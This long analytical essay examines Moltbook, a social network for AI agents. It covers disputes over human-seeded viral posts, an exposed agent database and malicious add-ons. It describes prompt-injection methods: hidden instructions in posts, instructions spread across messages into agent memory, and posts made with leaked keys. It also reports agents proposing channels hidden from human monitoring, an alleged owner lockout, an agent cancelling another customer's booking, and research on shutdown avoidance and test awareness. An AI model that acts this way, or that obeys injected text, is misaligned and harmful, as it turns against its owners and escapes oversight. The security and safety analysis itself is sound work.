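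The story continued to circulate despite these doubts. AI Safety Newsletter's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, retold it with the word "allegedly" and followed its examples with a warning about attribution. The case is too weak to use as evidence that an agent had escaped its owner's control.

### Why the traced posts cannot stand for the whole site

These cases are weak evidence about Moltbook as a whole. Stewart traced two of the three posts to marketers and found that the third was missing, but he chose all three because they had gone viral. People who want attention or customers will try harder than an unprompted agent to write something that goes viral.

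A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose people seeded only 2 percent of posts, and one in 100 seeded posts went viral on X, compared with one in 10,000 of the others. Out of 10,000 posts, about two of the 200 seeded posts and one of the 9,800 others would go viral, on average. Two thirds of the viral posts would then be human-seeded. The share would also be two thirds if people had seeded two thirds of all posts and seeded posts were no more likely to go viral. Tracing viral posts can't distinguish between these two cases.

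Mowshowitz wrote that most of Moltbook was mostly real, but that the more viral something was, the more likely it was to be fake in some sense. Alexander observed in Astral Codex Ten that comments arrived too fast for people to have typed them all, which is consistent with Mowshowitz's view but doesn't show how many of them people had prompted. Ning Li later classified six viral cases by the timing of posts and, Complex reported, found none that clearly began with an autonomous agent, but those cases were also chosen for their fame.

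Moltbook's own rankings were no better as a sample. An agent called Shellraiser declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, by far the most on the site up to then. Alexander did not believe Moltbook had that many agents and concluded that the owner had found a way to manufacture votes. A cryptocurrency token in Shellraiser's name soon had a stated value of $4.35 million, a figure he also distrusted.

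A fair estimate would need a random sample of posts and the instructions each agent had received. Alexander looked for some of those instructions by searching X for owners who discussed their prompts. He found four cases, including one agent that had posted about its prompt instead of following it. Most of the instructions amounted to "go viral" or "be crazy". He warned that the sample was small and that owners who had dictated their agents' best lines might be less willing to admit it.

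Those prompts also make it hard to count how many posts came from people. An owner who types "go viral" has influenced the result, and perhaps made an ominous post more likely, but the model still has to come up with the secret language or the religion. Alexander thought such a prompt was fairly neutral and would have found the resulting behavior moderately interesting, but someone else could reasonably call the same post human-seeded. Stewart told Fortune that the site probably held a mixture of human writing, AI writing and something in between. The estimated human share depends heavily on how one classifies the posts in between.

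## Security researchers turn attention to exposed data and hijacked agents

While people on X argued over who had written the famous posts, Jamieson O'Reilly discovered that anyone could have posted as any agent. BeyondMachines' *Researcher Reports that AI Social Network Moltbook Leaks All AI Agent Authentication* dates the discovery to 31 January, the day after Karpathy's post. By the following Tuesday, security specialists were telling reporters that the strange conversations were distracting people from more ordinary dangers. Moltbook had exposed private data, and it was feeding strangers' text to agents that could read their owners' email.

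### The disclosures

O'Reilly first reported the problem privately to Schlicht, who replied that he would have AI try to fix it, according to Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* (2026) recounts that O'Reilly sent instructions, heard nothing for a day, and in that time found that the flaw affected the whole system. He then wrote on X that Moltbook was exposing its "entire database to the public with no protection". In the same post, reproduced in The AI Times' *Moltbook Database Exposed* (2026), he warned Karpathy that the exposed data included the key to his agent.

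The news site 404 Media then independently confirmed that it could read the agents' keys in the database. With O'Reilly's permission, its reporters used the flaw to change his Moltbook account.

Researchers at Wiz had independently found the same flaw. They contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January and helped with repairs until 01:00 the next morning. On 2 February they published *Hacking Moltbook*, the fullest account of the problem.

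### Why a visible key opened everything

Moltbook's website ran code in each visitor's browser that connected to the site's database. That code contained the database's address and a key, and anyone could read both. This alone was not a mistake, because Supabase, the service that hosted the database, expects websites to publish this kind of key, which does little more than identify the project.

Rules attached to the data are supposed to protect it. Each row in a database table holds one record, such as an agent or a message. When a developer turns on what Supabase calls row-level security, the database checks every request against rules about who may read or change each row. For example, a rule could let everyone read a public post but let only the people in a private conversation read its messages. Moltbook had no such rules, so the database treated anyone with the public key as an administrator.

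O'Reilly said that two short database commands would have turned on the protection, but the repair took several rounds because Wiz kept finding more open tables. By 00:13 UTC Moltbook had closed the ones that held agents' keys, owners' details and private messages. Eighteen minutes later, Wiz found that it could still rewrite any post on the site. It had tested this by replacing the text of one post with a notice about the test, and it could not change the post back after Moltbook blocked editing at 00:44. Wiz then found three more open tables, which Moltbook closed at 01:00.

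Schlicht had said publicly he "didn't write one line of code" for the site. According to Reuters' *‘Moltbook’ social media site for AI agents had big security hole*, Wiz cofounder Ami Luttwak called the hole a classic byproduct of "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and AI writes it. O'Reilly emphasized speed more, telling Reuters that the site's popularity exploded before anyone thought to check the database. The two explanations are compatible. People who write their own code also leave databases open, but someone who has never read the code is less likely to notice the mistake.

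### What strangers could read and change

Wiz estimated that about 4.75 million records were open to anyone. They included:

- the secret keys of about 1.5 million agents
- about 35,000 email addresses
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, which Moltbook had stored without encryption

Not all of the people whose email addresses were exposed had an agent on the site. Reuters reported that more than 6,000 were owners' addresses. The other 29,631 came from people who had signed up for early access to a planned product for developers. Moltbook showed owners' X names publicly, but the email addresses were supposed to be private.

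Some of the private conversations contained OpenAI API keys, which agents had sent each other in plain text. Anyone who copied a key could have used OpenAI's services at the key owner's expense. Moltbook could not cancel the keys because OpenAI had issued them.

404 Media reported in its headline that anyone could take control of any agent on the site. This was true of the agents' Moltbook accounts, but not of the computers the agents ran on. With an agent's key, a stranger could post, comment and send messages in its name. O'Reilly gave Gizmodo the example of someone promoting a cryptocurrency scam through Karpathy's agent. To reach an owner's files, an attacker would also have had to trick the agent itself.

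Closing the database did not disable any keys that people had already copied. O'Reilly said that if Moltbook replaced every key, it would lock out all the agents and have no way to send them new ones. He assumed it had left the old keys working, but could not confirm this because Schlicht had stopped answering him. Wiz deleted the data it had accessed. It did not report any theft of data before the repair, but did not rule it out.

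Agents also gave away personal details without any break-in. Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* (2026) describes asking agents for interviews about their humans. The replies included first names, and one mentioned cameras in a chicken coop. The researcher considered none of this especially sensitive by itself, but thought somebody could combine such details to identify an owner.

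The harm could also reach people who had never heard of Moltbook. Transformer's *Moltbook isn’t an AI zoo. It’s an unsecured AI biolab* describes a demonstration in which a researcher tricked an OpenClaw agent into sending its owner's emails to an attacker. Those emails would include messages from friends and colleagues who had not agreed to let an experimental agent read them.

### Eighty-eight accounts per owner

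Wiz found records of about 17,000 human owners in the database, while Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents, or about 88 per owner. Wiz concluded that the site "was largely humans operating fleets of bots".

Journalists drew conclusions that do not follow from the ratio. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, wrote that Wiz had found the vast majority of the agents "were not autonomous at all". CTech's *The revolutionary AI social network is largely humans operating fleets of bots* took the findings to suggest that people, not machines, generated much of the activity.

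Wiz's average of 88 accounts per owner describes few, if any, real owners. O'Reilly told Gizmodo that owners had verified only a little over 16,000 accounts, which is close to one for each of the 17,000 owners. Nobody had claimed the other 1.47 million or so, which Wiz's average includes even though those owners may have had nothing to do with them.

A few people running scripts could also have created a large share of the accounts. The site did not limit registrations, and Nagli tested this by creating more than 400,000 accounts himself, according to Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20,000 emails*. If those were still in the total, removing them would leave about 1.1 million accounts, or 65 per owner, which means his test alone would have raised the average by more than a third.

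More importantly, the ratio compares accounts with owners and leaves out posts, which most accounts never made. Whether someone had one agent or 88, they could have typed the posts themselves or left a language model to write them. Every OpenClaw agent has an owner, so finding a person behind an account is not evidence that the person wrote its posts.

The figures are a good reason not to believe that 1.5 million agents were conversing on the site, so anyone frightened mainly by that number had less reason to worry. Wiz was also right that Moltbook had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI or to "a human with a script". People could therefore have written the posts, but this doesn't show how many they wrote.

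### How a post could hijack an agent

Many specialists were more worried about the agents than about the database. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", traced the problem to the way language models process text. A model receives its owner's request and the text of a web page as one sequence, and it cannot reliably tell which instructions to follow. If an owner asks it to summarize a page that contains an instruction to do something else, the model may follow that instruction.

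How much damage this does depends on what the agent can reach. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three abilities that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text that an attacker could have written
- the ability to communicate externally

An agent that can read strangers' posts, access private data and send messages out can follow an attacker's instructions to find that data and leak it. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the leak. For example, an agent that reads strangers' posts but has no private data has nothing to leak.

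A typical OpenClaw agent on Moltbook had access to private data, often including its owner's email. It could also send messages and use the web, and Moltbook exposed it to untrusted content. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* describes the site as a large stream of untrusted text that agents had explicit instructions "to read, interpret, and act on". Some owners bought a separate computer for their agent, which protected the files on their main one, but Willison pointed out that they still connected the agent to their private email, which left the inbox exposed.

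He also worried that Moltbook's owner might turn malicious or an intruder might take over the site, since agents regularly fetched instructions from it. Wiz's test made a related danger more concrete. Anyone able to edit posts could have put hidden instructions into popular ones that many agents would read.

Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026), published the day after Moltbook opened, added a fourth element, persistent memory. Because OpenClaw agents keep notes between sessions, an attack does not have to work immediately. An attacker could spread instructions over several messages that each look harmless, and the agent might save them and act on the combination days later. A filter that inspects each message as it arrives could miss this. The security company also noted that OpenClaw stored everything in the same way,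 whether from the owner or a website, so it had no basis for trusting some memories less than others.

O'Reilly described a version of this that used Moltbook's leaked keys. Agents read their own past posts and tend to trust them, so someone with an agent's key could post instructions in its name, and the agent might later follow them as if it had written them itself.

None of these attacks is certain to work. Willison wrote that the latest models were better at recognizing and refusing malicious instructions, though "a very long way from being guaranteed safe". He was also suspicious of products advertised as stopping 95 percent of attacks. An attacker can keep rewording an instruction and trying again, so such a defense will eventually let an attack through.

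### Malicious add-ons

Criminals were already using a simpler method, which was to spread malicious code through the skills that OpenClaw's users share on a public site called ClawHub. A skill can include code that runs on the owner's machine, so installing one from a stranger is much like installing any unknown program. Before he turned to Moltbook, O'Reilly had demonstrated the danger to 404 Media by using ClawHub to attack OpenClaw's users.

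Real attackers did the same. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, cites a report by the group OpenSourceMalware, which found 14 fake skills uploaded within days. The skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected the computers of people who installed them. Attackers used one, which reached ClawHub's front page, to persuade users to paste in a command that downloaded software for stealing data or cryptocurrency. Transformer soon reported hundreds of malicious skills.

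Malicious skills remained a problem after Moltbook's first weeks. Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, later found two skills that stole information from Macs. It found another whose author had padded the file until it was too big for the security scanners to check. OpenClaw has since begun working with the chipmaker NVIDIA to analyze every skill.

These attacks could be carried out without an autonomous agent or a social network. Moltbook made the problem worse mainly by giving attackers another place to advertise, and Tenable reported that some of the skills promoted there contained malware.

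### What the specialists concluded

In *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, told readers who cared about their privacy or the security of their devices, "don't use OpenClaw. Period." Karpathy also advised people not to run it, though he was far more excited by the site. Marcus compared OpenClaw to AutoGPT, an agent program from 2023 that people abandoned because it got stuck in loops and made things up. He expected OpenClaw to make similar errors, with more access to people's passwords and files. He also told readers not to type a password on a friend's computer if it had OpenClaw installed, and called the danger "chatbot transmitted disease".

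Marcus had little interest in what the agents were saying and dismissed one bot's claim to have a sister as "chatbot garbage". The security researcher Nathan Hamiel explained to him why ordinary protections did not help. A phone stops each app from reading other apps' data, but an agent acts as its owner and can access whatever the owner can.

Willison shared much of this worry and had not dared to install OpenClaw. He called it his "current pick for most likely to result in a Challenger disaster", referring to the space shuttle that exploded in 1986 after managers ignored safety warnings. Nolan applied the remark to Moltbook, but Willison was writing about OpenClaw. He expected people to take increasing risks as long as nothing terrible happened. Unlike Marcus, he thought telling people to stay away would not be enough, because the assistants were obviously useful. One had bought its owner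 a car by negotiating with several dealers over email. Willison wanted somebody to build a safe version and considered a Google DeepMind design called CaMeL the most promising approach, but he had not seen a convincing implementation.

George Chalhoub, a professor at University College London, told Nolan that the agents' conversations were "mostly performative" and that people had faked some of them. He still valued Moltbook as a live demonstration of what security researchers had warned about. If 770,000 "toy agents" could cause so much chaos, he asked, what would happen when agents managed companies' infrastructure or financial transactions? His figure was one of the site's inflated totals, though a smaller one would arguably strengthen his point, since fewer agents would have caused the same trouble. But companies usually restrict their software much more tightly than hobbyists restrict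 OpenClaw, so the comparison may not hold.

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, called Moltbook "a wake-up call in many ways" and wanted people to start reducing the risks as early as possible. Nagli was more concerned with authenticity, telling Nolan, "No one is checking what is real and what is not." He expected more sites like Moltbook to be built by AI and become famous within hours, before anyone had checked them for security flaws.

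Several of these warnings came from companies that sell security products. Tenable's account of its researcher's experience ends by recommending the company's own products for detecting OpenClaw. Sailesh Mishra, who wrote about Moltbook for Palo Alto Networks, works in product marketing there, according to the company's *The Four Horsemen of Agentic Risk*. Wiz sells cloud security, and Alphabet was in the process of buying it.

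This is a reason to be cautious about broad predictions, but not to doubt the database exposure, which 404 Media confirmed and Moltbook fixed. Palo Alto Networks checked OpenClaw against an industry list of ten risks from agents and found it susceptible to all ten. One was uncontrolled action between agents, though the company wrote that OpenClaw worked as a single agent and that future versions might not.

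### Whether the autonomy posts were a distraction

Nolan reported that security researchers saw the spectacle as a distraction. Transformer argued that the debate over whether the site was Skynet or a prank mattered less on closer inspection, and compared Moltbook to a badly secured virology lab. Much of this is persuasive, because Moltbook exposed thousands of people's email addresses regardless of whether an agent, a marketer or a comedian wrote the famous posts. The security findings also gave people practical steps to take, such as disconnecting an agent from their email, which the reports of a lobster religion did not.

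The security specialists were also making forecasts. The open database and the malicious skills were established facts, but mass hijacking of agents was not. The Tenable researcher had "minimal success" getting agents to run a command, though some gave up information. The researcher saw no sign that anyone was compromising agents in bulk. In a passage Marcus quotes, Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam, who were tracking the site, reported that AI-to-AI manipulation was "both effective and scalable". They had only a few days of data, and later studies measured how common malicious posts were.

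The two concerns also overlap. People who found the posts alarming feared that many agents would act together outside their owners' control, and hijacking could cause this even if the agents had no goals of their own. O'Reilly asked Gizmodo's readers to imagine someone planting instructions in "hundreds of thousands of agents simultaneously". Mishra (2026), in *The Moltbook Case and How We Need to Think about Agent Security*, added that each post or vote may look harmless, so coordination and feedback loops are very hard to spot before they do damage unless someone can see the whole network. This is true whether an attacker started the behavior, an owner started it as a joke, or it came from tendencies the models share.

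This supports only part of the case for alarm, however. A hijacked agent serves the attacker's aims, so hijackings don't show whether models would develop hostile aims by themselves. To learn that, researchers need to know what agents do when nobody is manipulating them. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, took the security problems seriously and advised readers not to install OpenClaw. He also thought the way bots talk reveals something about how well they match human values, even if they are not conscious.

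An agent can also harm others while helping its owner, and better defenses against strangers would not remove that risk. In August 2026, an OpenClaw agent found that a gym's booking system did not check who was canceling a reservation, and it removed another customer to move its owner up the waiting list, according to a message reproduced in Willison's *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (2026).

The open database also made it harder to tell whether agents had acted autonomously. The access rules had probably been missing since the launch. If so, anyone who found the key could have posted as any agent, or rewritten its posts, while the famous screenshots were appearing. Wiz wrote that this raised questions about every post, vote and karma score from the period. Skeptics could cite it as a reason to doubt that agents wrote the alarming posts, but it also made hoaxes harder to prove, because an owner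 accused of writing a post could blame an intruder. An early screenshot might show that nobody had altered a post later, but not who had sent it. If O'Reilly was right that Moltbook never replaced the leaked keys, posts made after the repair are open to the same doubt.

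## Safety organizations: warnings with doubts about the evidence

AI safety groups had to decide what to tell their readers while people were still arguing over who had written the posts. Most mentioned the doubt, but some of their conclusions depended on the answer much more than others. One way to compare their warnings is to ask how much of each would still hold if people had seeded every viral post.

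### The Center for AI Safety's examples

The Center for AI Safety published its account on 2 February, five days after Moltbook opened. In AI Safety Newsletter, Nick Stockton and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, listed five things that had alarmed people:

- proposals for an "agent-only language" that would evade human monitoring
- one agent's call for encrypted channels that not even humans could read
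- an encrypted message proposing that agents coordinate and share resources
- an agent's list of what it would need to survive without its owner, including money, portable memory and a dead man's switch, which acts automatically when somebody stops responding
- the "save the environment" bot, which had allegedly locked out its owner

Three of the five were already in doubt: the proposals for a language, the call for encryption and the lockout. On the same day, Reason (2026) reported Stewart's findings about the posts on secrecy, and Alexander published his own doubts about the call for encryption and the lockout. Stockton and Hendrycks mentioned none of this, though they may have finished writing before either article appeared. A reader of AI Safety Newsletter later asked in the comments how confident they were that the lockout had happened and whether it could have been a prank. Stewart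 had not traced the encrypted message or the survival list, so there was no particular reason to suspect that a human had written them, but it could not be ruled out.

Stockton and Hendrycks warned in one paragraph of the newsletter that posts might come from pranksters, or from people prompting their agents to look disruptive. They were less careful in describing the site, writing that agents "decide autonomously" whether to post, that humans were not permitted to post, and that credentials verified the agents. In fact, people could post with an agent's key or tell the agent what to post. The headline, "Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior", had no caveat. The writer Claire Berlinski recommended the newsletter to other readers as "exactly, but exactly, what the most alarmist of the doomers predicted".

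Stockton and Hendrycks called the results "a harbinger". They argued that watching agents interact shows more clearly what each one tends to do. This would not hold for posts that people had seeded, because a post that an owner requested mostly reflects what the owner wanted. They also argued that interactions among many agents can be unpredictable, as in other complex systems, which may well be true, though seeded posts would not be evidence for it.

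Their remaining claim was that Moltbook showed how easily a society of AI systems could arise without strong human control. This claim holds up best because it rests largely on what people did, regardless of who wrote the famous posts. Within days, thousands of owners had sent agents with access to their files and email to a public forum full of strangers' text.

### Stewart's case for worrying about scheming

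Harlan Stewart helped discredit the viral screenshots, but he still thought the danger they seemed to show was real. "AI scheming is a real thing that we should care about," he told Field, adding that it could become more common. Scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Stewart cited research in which OpenAI models had tried to avoid being shut down. He also mentioned evaluation awareness in Anthropic's models, which had seemed to behave differently when they detected a test.

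He did not think Moltbook added much to this evidence, because owners could steer their agents with prompts. It was "just not a very clean experiment", he said. But he told Huamani that agents able to do tasks by themselves were "not science fiction", and that the industry's explicit goal was to build ones that could do anything a person could, but better.

Stewart did not rely on any of the viral posts, so his position would be unaffected even if people had seeded all of them. It also means Moltbook gave people who agreed with him no new reason to fear scheming. Kat Woods's argument for pausing AI development, however, was weaker if the lockout story was a hoax.

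Laboratory research also has a weakness. Researchers running a controlled test know what instructions the model received, which outsiders did not know on Moltbook, but a model that recognizes the test may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran into this problem in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41 to 51 percent of samples, Astra remarked that it might be in a test, and Apollo had only three days for its work. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Moltbook's agents could also tell that people were watching, as their complaints about screenshots showed, so evidence from the site had this weakness in addition to the unknown instructions.

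Britain's AI Security Institute later reported a case in which the agents' origin was not in question. Its *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that agents in one of the institute's own cybersecurity tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute had deliberately given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the case does not show how agents behave under normal conditions. But as evidence that agents can act in ways nobody approved, it is much better than a screenshot.

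### The charge that MIRI was minimizing

Melinda Chu accused Stewart's employer, MIRI, of playing the episode down to protect Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz called the accusation bizarre. He wrote that MIRI would never keep quiet for Anthropic's sake, and that nobody in the community that fears AI could kill everyone was trying to suppress the story. Alexander had rushed out an essay, and Mowshowitz himself was covering the site at great length. He described the episode as "a highly positive development" because it would wake people up.

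This is a convincing answer to Chu, who seems to have treated doubts about a few screenshots as doubts about the risk itself, although Stewart had distinguished the two. Stewart also avoided the opposite mistake, which is tempting because people who value an episode as a wake-up call have a motive to be less critical of its weakest examples.

### ControlAI on what agents might become

ControlAI, which campaigns to prohibit the development of superintelligence, was more careful about the facts than the Center for AI Safety had been. Its *AI Agents Enter the Chat* (2026), circulating by 10 February, had the advantage of appearing after Wiz's findings. It said that humans could impersonate agents on the site. Instead of repeating the advertised number of agents, it estimated that there were probably at least thousands. It judged that some of the most viral posts were likely directed by humans,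 while much of the rest looked "organically artificial".

ControlAI also told its readers not to be frightened by what the agents were discussing. It wrote that the agents could not create a secret language and that agents with roughly these skills had existed for some time. It warned about later systems. Even if developers could make each agent safe by itself, which ControlAI thought they could not yet do, a large group might behave unpredictably and escape human control. It asked readers to imagine millions of AIs as capable as people but communicating a hundred times faster.

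ControlAI would have had to change very little in its newsletter if people had seeded all the viral posts. But Moltbook also provided little support for ControlAI's forecast. The newsletter described agents talking, but gave no example of a group of them doing something worse than its members would have done alone. It gave readers a reason to take the question seriously but didn't help them judge how likely the danger was.

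### Whether Moltbook was a useful experiment

Mowshowitz found the site interesting despite the fake posts. He wrote that almost all the examples were "close variations on things that have been observed elsewhere", in settings where he was confident that the behavior was real. Some people objected that Moltbook was therefore nothing new. He replied that only a small group had known what to expect, and that even for them the site's scale and chaos made it worth watching. He also considered the public's reaction informative.

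He thought it was a good time to find out what could go wrong, because the agents were not very capable and talked in the open, mostly in English. He expected nearly all the damage to fall on owners who had chosen to "load up a bazooka and mount it on a roomba". But he warned that this would not last. He thought a bot like the one told to save the environment would soon be able to copy itself to a rented server before anybody could unplug it.

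Alexander took a similar view in Astral Codex Ten. He hoped AI companies would not stop the site, because he would rather see AIs act strangely while they were "silly lobster-Redditors that can be shut down easily". But Kevin Fischer, who had worked for years on identity and action in AI, called it "playing with fire" to encourage large numbers of agents with no moral grounding while giving them full access to people's resources.

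Mowshowitz was too confident about who would be harmed. The exposed email addresses showed that the site could also harm people who had no agent on it. But his broader point that the stakes were low was reasonable, because a more capable system could do much more harm.

If people had seeded every viral post, the posts would be almost no evidence of what agents do unprompted, and Mowshowitz would have to rely on the earlier cases. Readers could still learn a lot about people from them. Owners gave agents dangerous access for fun, and some apparently worked hard to make them look menacing. Mowshowitz expected people to create such scenarios both on purpose and by accident, and a system that does harm because its owner asked for it is still a problem for everyone else.

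Even a post prompted by an agent's owner can be evidence about the model. Alexander thought that some agents were doing "a pretty good simulacrum of evil plotting", and he suspected that if they became competent enough, the pretend plotting would become real. Their training is supposed to prevent that. He thought the agents might stop once a plot became serious, treating it as a game that had gone far enough, or that training that works in ordinary chats might fail in an unfamiliar setting where the model is playing a lobster. A plot written at an owner's request shows that the model will play along, but not whether it would carry the plot out.

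An evaluations engineer at Apollo Research suggested a modest way to check whether talk on the site led to anything. Agents sometimes wrote that they would raise a subject with their human. The engineer considered collecting such posts and asking a sample of the owners, through X, whether the agent had done so. The engineer admitted this would be "a lossy metric", and it would depend on owners answering honestly. But it would test what agents did away from the forum, which screenshots of posts don't show.

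### Ball's case for governing societies of agents

Dean Ball argued that somebody would have to set rules for societies of agents because he expected people to eventually create trillions of agents. His argument did not depend on the Moltbook posts. He thought it "clearly insane" to argue that these societies needed no governance, though he also thought nearly every AI policy proposed so far was bad.

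He expected private companies to do most of the governing. In a 2025 essay, he had argued that real sovereignty over the internet belongs to companies such as Apple, Google and Cloudflare, and increasingly to OpenAI and Anthropic, rather than to governments.

Moltbook fits this account fairly well. Its operators controlled the instructions that agents fetched, and Anthropic could probably have silenced much of the site by withdrawing Claude. Alexander thought it fairly likely that somebody at a leading AI company would get scared and cut off OpenClaw's access or retrain Claude to refuse such games. But owners could switch to models they can download and run themselves, which are much harder for a company to control, so governance by AI companies would be least effective on the owners most determined to avoid it.

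Mowshowitz agreed that Ball's questions needed answers but considered them the bare minimum. He thought Ball was describing the most normal future still possible, and that the real one would probably be stranger and more dangerous.

### What testing one agent at a time can miss

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly name certain dangers in advance, such as help with making biological weapons, and require new models to be tested for them. Some writers thought Moltbook showed a gap in this approach. Testers who examine a single model may miss a danger that appears only when many agents interact, and they will not design a test for group behavior that nobody has foreseen. Tech Policy Press' *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent*, which appeared after 17 February, argued that harm can emerge from the way agents interact "even when no individual model appears to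 violate policy".

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent that reads a false rumor repeats it one time in ten. If five other agents read each post, each post leads to an average of half a new post, and the rumor dies out. If fifty read each post, each leads to an average of five more, and the rumor spreads until it runs out of new readers. The model is the same in both cases. A test of one agent could measure how often it repeats rumors, but whether a rumor spreads also depends on how many agents read each post.

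The general argument does not require any viral post to be authentic, because the rumor spreads the same way even if a person wrote the first post. But Moltbook was not a very good example of it. The best-documented harms at the time came from an open database and malicious add-ons, neither of which required agents to interact. Testers can also check an agent for vulnerability to prompt injection by examining it alone. Holtz found that most comments got no reply, which gave little sign that ideas were spreading widely.

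Nor had everyone failed to foresee the problem. Hammond (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, set out a classification of such dangers a year before Moltbook opened. It distinguishes three ways in which groups of agents can fail:

- miscoordination, when agents with compatible goals fail to work together
- conflict, when their goals differ and they work against each other
- collusion, when they cooperate in ways that people do not want

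It also names seven conditions that can contribute to these failures, including network effects, as in the rumor example, and selection pressures, which on Moltbook could come from votes that favor some kinds of posts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025) offered the work as a basis for policymakers. The viral posts seemed to show the beginnings of collusion, but they would not be evidence of it if people had seeded them. Even then, network effects and weak security could still cause trouble.

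If the Cooperative AI Foundation, Britain's AI Security Institute or Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems resist human control, made a statement about Moltbook in those weeks, it attracted little attention.

### Warnings about the people behind the agents

Some organizations started from the premise that humans were involved. Cascade Institute's *What we can learn about AI from Moltbook* described the site as theater in which bots prompted by humans played an emerging superintelligence, but considered it a mistake to dismiss Moltbook, mainly because of its security holes. At the Institute for Security and Technology, Tran (2026) worried in *Lessons from Moltbook* that such sites could help people run fraud and influence operations on a larger scale. This concern is stronger if people seeded the viral posts, because someone who controls many agents can make one opinion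 look like a crowd's.

A security center at Britain's Alan Turing Institute first published *Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) on 12 February, and LLRX also ran it. The center concluded that people had orchestrated many of the viral moments and that many of the fears were misplaced, though it considered security a legitimate concern. It had already studied simulated societies of AI agents in a project called Willowbrook, and saw Moltbook as a much larger and less controlled version of them.

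The center found the role of mischief most striking. Discussions of AI misuse usually concern criminals, or well-meaning people who do not understand the risks. On Moltbook, some users just wanted to see what would happen, and the worldwide attention gave others a reason to provoke or invent more incidents. The center concluded that policies dealing only with the technology would "miss half the problem". It also warned that fabricated incidents can lead the public to underestimate the risk as well as overestimate it.

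## What staff at AI companies and the software's makers said

People who build models and agents had a commercial interest in how the public interpreted Moltbook. Most of them commented in newsletters, on social media or on a conference stage, and did not present their remarks as company policy. Anthropic was the AI company most closely involved, since most of the agents seemed to run on its Claude models.

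### Clark's "agent ecology"

Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, writes the AI research newsletter Import AI. On Sunday 1 February he scrolled through Moltbook and found it "dizzying". Clark (2026), in *Into the mist*, compared it to "reading reddit if 90% of the posters were aliens pretending to be humans". The big posts that day included speculation that agents should treat Claude as a god, and an account of what it was like to switch from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. There were also cryptocurrency scams.

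His main claim was that Moltbook was the first "agent ecology" that "combines scale with the messiness of the real world". He did not define the term but used it for a large population of agents that share a place to read and write. He likened the site to a demonstration by the Wright brothers, presumably meaning that it was crude but showed something could be done. He wrote that earlier demonstrations had involved tens or perhaps hundreds of agents. One of the best known was Smallville, a 2023 project in which researchers at Stanford and Google had 25 agents play the residents of a small town. According to Platformer, those agents needed a lot of prompting.

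Clark put the number of agents on Moltbook in the tens of thousands, ignoring the site's claim of 1.5 million. Zerhoudi and colleagues later counted the accounts that had posted, and their count makes Clark's estimate plausible.

He then asked what would happen when:

- agents have a cryptocurrency they can use to trade with each other
- people post paid tasks for agents, and agents post paid tasks for people
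- somebody trains new models on the best of Moltbook, and those models start posting there
- models that anyone can download become good enough to run such agents

He also asked how agents might use the site to influence newcomers and coordinate on a large scale. These questions were effectively predictions, because he added that all of it would happen "unusually quickly and at an unusual scale". He gave no dates or probabilities, so it is hard to judge how accurate the predictions are.

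### How the predictions would work

The prediction about training involves reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model attempt tasks and adjusts it to favor whatever earns a reward. Clark imagined somebody filtering Moltbook for rich discussion, or for provable solutions to real problems, and building a training environment from the result. Where the posts came from would matter much more for discussion than for solutions, since a bug fix works whether a person or an agent wrote it. A filter for interesting discussion would probably pick up many posts that owners had asked for because they were interesting, and the next models would learn from them.

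Platformer reported a more dramatic version, in which agents coordinate on Moltbook because they know that future models will train on it. In his essay, Clark treated training on the site and agents influencing newcomers as separate matters. He came closer to Platformer's version in a short story at the end of the same issue, and said Moltbook had partly inspired the story. In it, agents publish essays on subjects such as the history of elevator design. The essays seem unremarkable to people but change the behavior of machines that read them, and nobody can train this weakness out of the machines. Though fictional, the story describes a problem for Alexander's hope that overseers could catch plotting early if agents talked in plain English, because people may read a text without noticing what it does to an agent.

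Clark predicted that once downloadable models were good enough, "your ability to control these agents via proprietary platforms drops to zero". This had already partly come true. One of his examples mentions Kimi K2.5, which is downloadable, and the agent that had invented a conversation with its owner ran on GLM-4.7-Flash, another downloadable model.

Clark expected much of the internet to become like Moltbook, full of agents using languages and currencies that people did not understand. He thought people would feel "increasingly alone" there and send "translation agents" to explain what was going on. He worried that other agents might sway these agents to stop working for the people who sent them. Most of Moltbook was in English, so it offered little evidence for his first prediction. His worry about loyalty had more support, since prompt injection can already turn an agent against its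 owner.

### An objection from a bot's owner

In the comments at Import AI, one reader claimed to run the bot behind a highly upvoted Moltbook post called "The Sufficiently Advanced AGI and the Mentality of Gods". The reader said they had asked Claude to write a script that connected an old system, built in 2024 for a Discord bot, to Moltbook and made it post periodically. The bot had "no general-purpose agentic capabilities" and very little information about what Moltbook was. The reader attributed its upvotes to the site's terrible engineering and suspected that the same was true of the other top posts.

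In a reply, someone who appears to be Clark thanked the owner but said this did not change much. The writer thought the important thing was that agents had a shared site where they could read and write text, and expected this to lead eventually to "some emergent effects". Another commenter objected that the AIs mostly ignored each other, which fits Holtz's findings.

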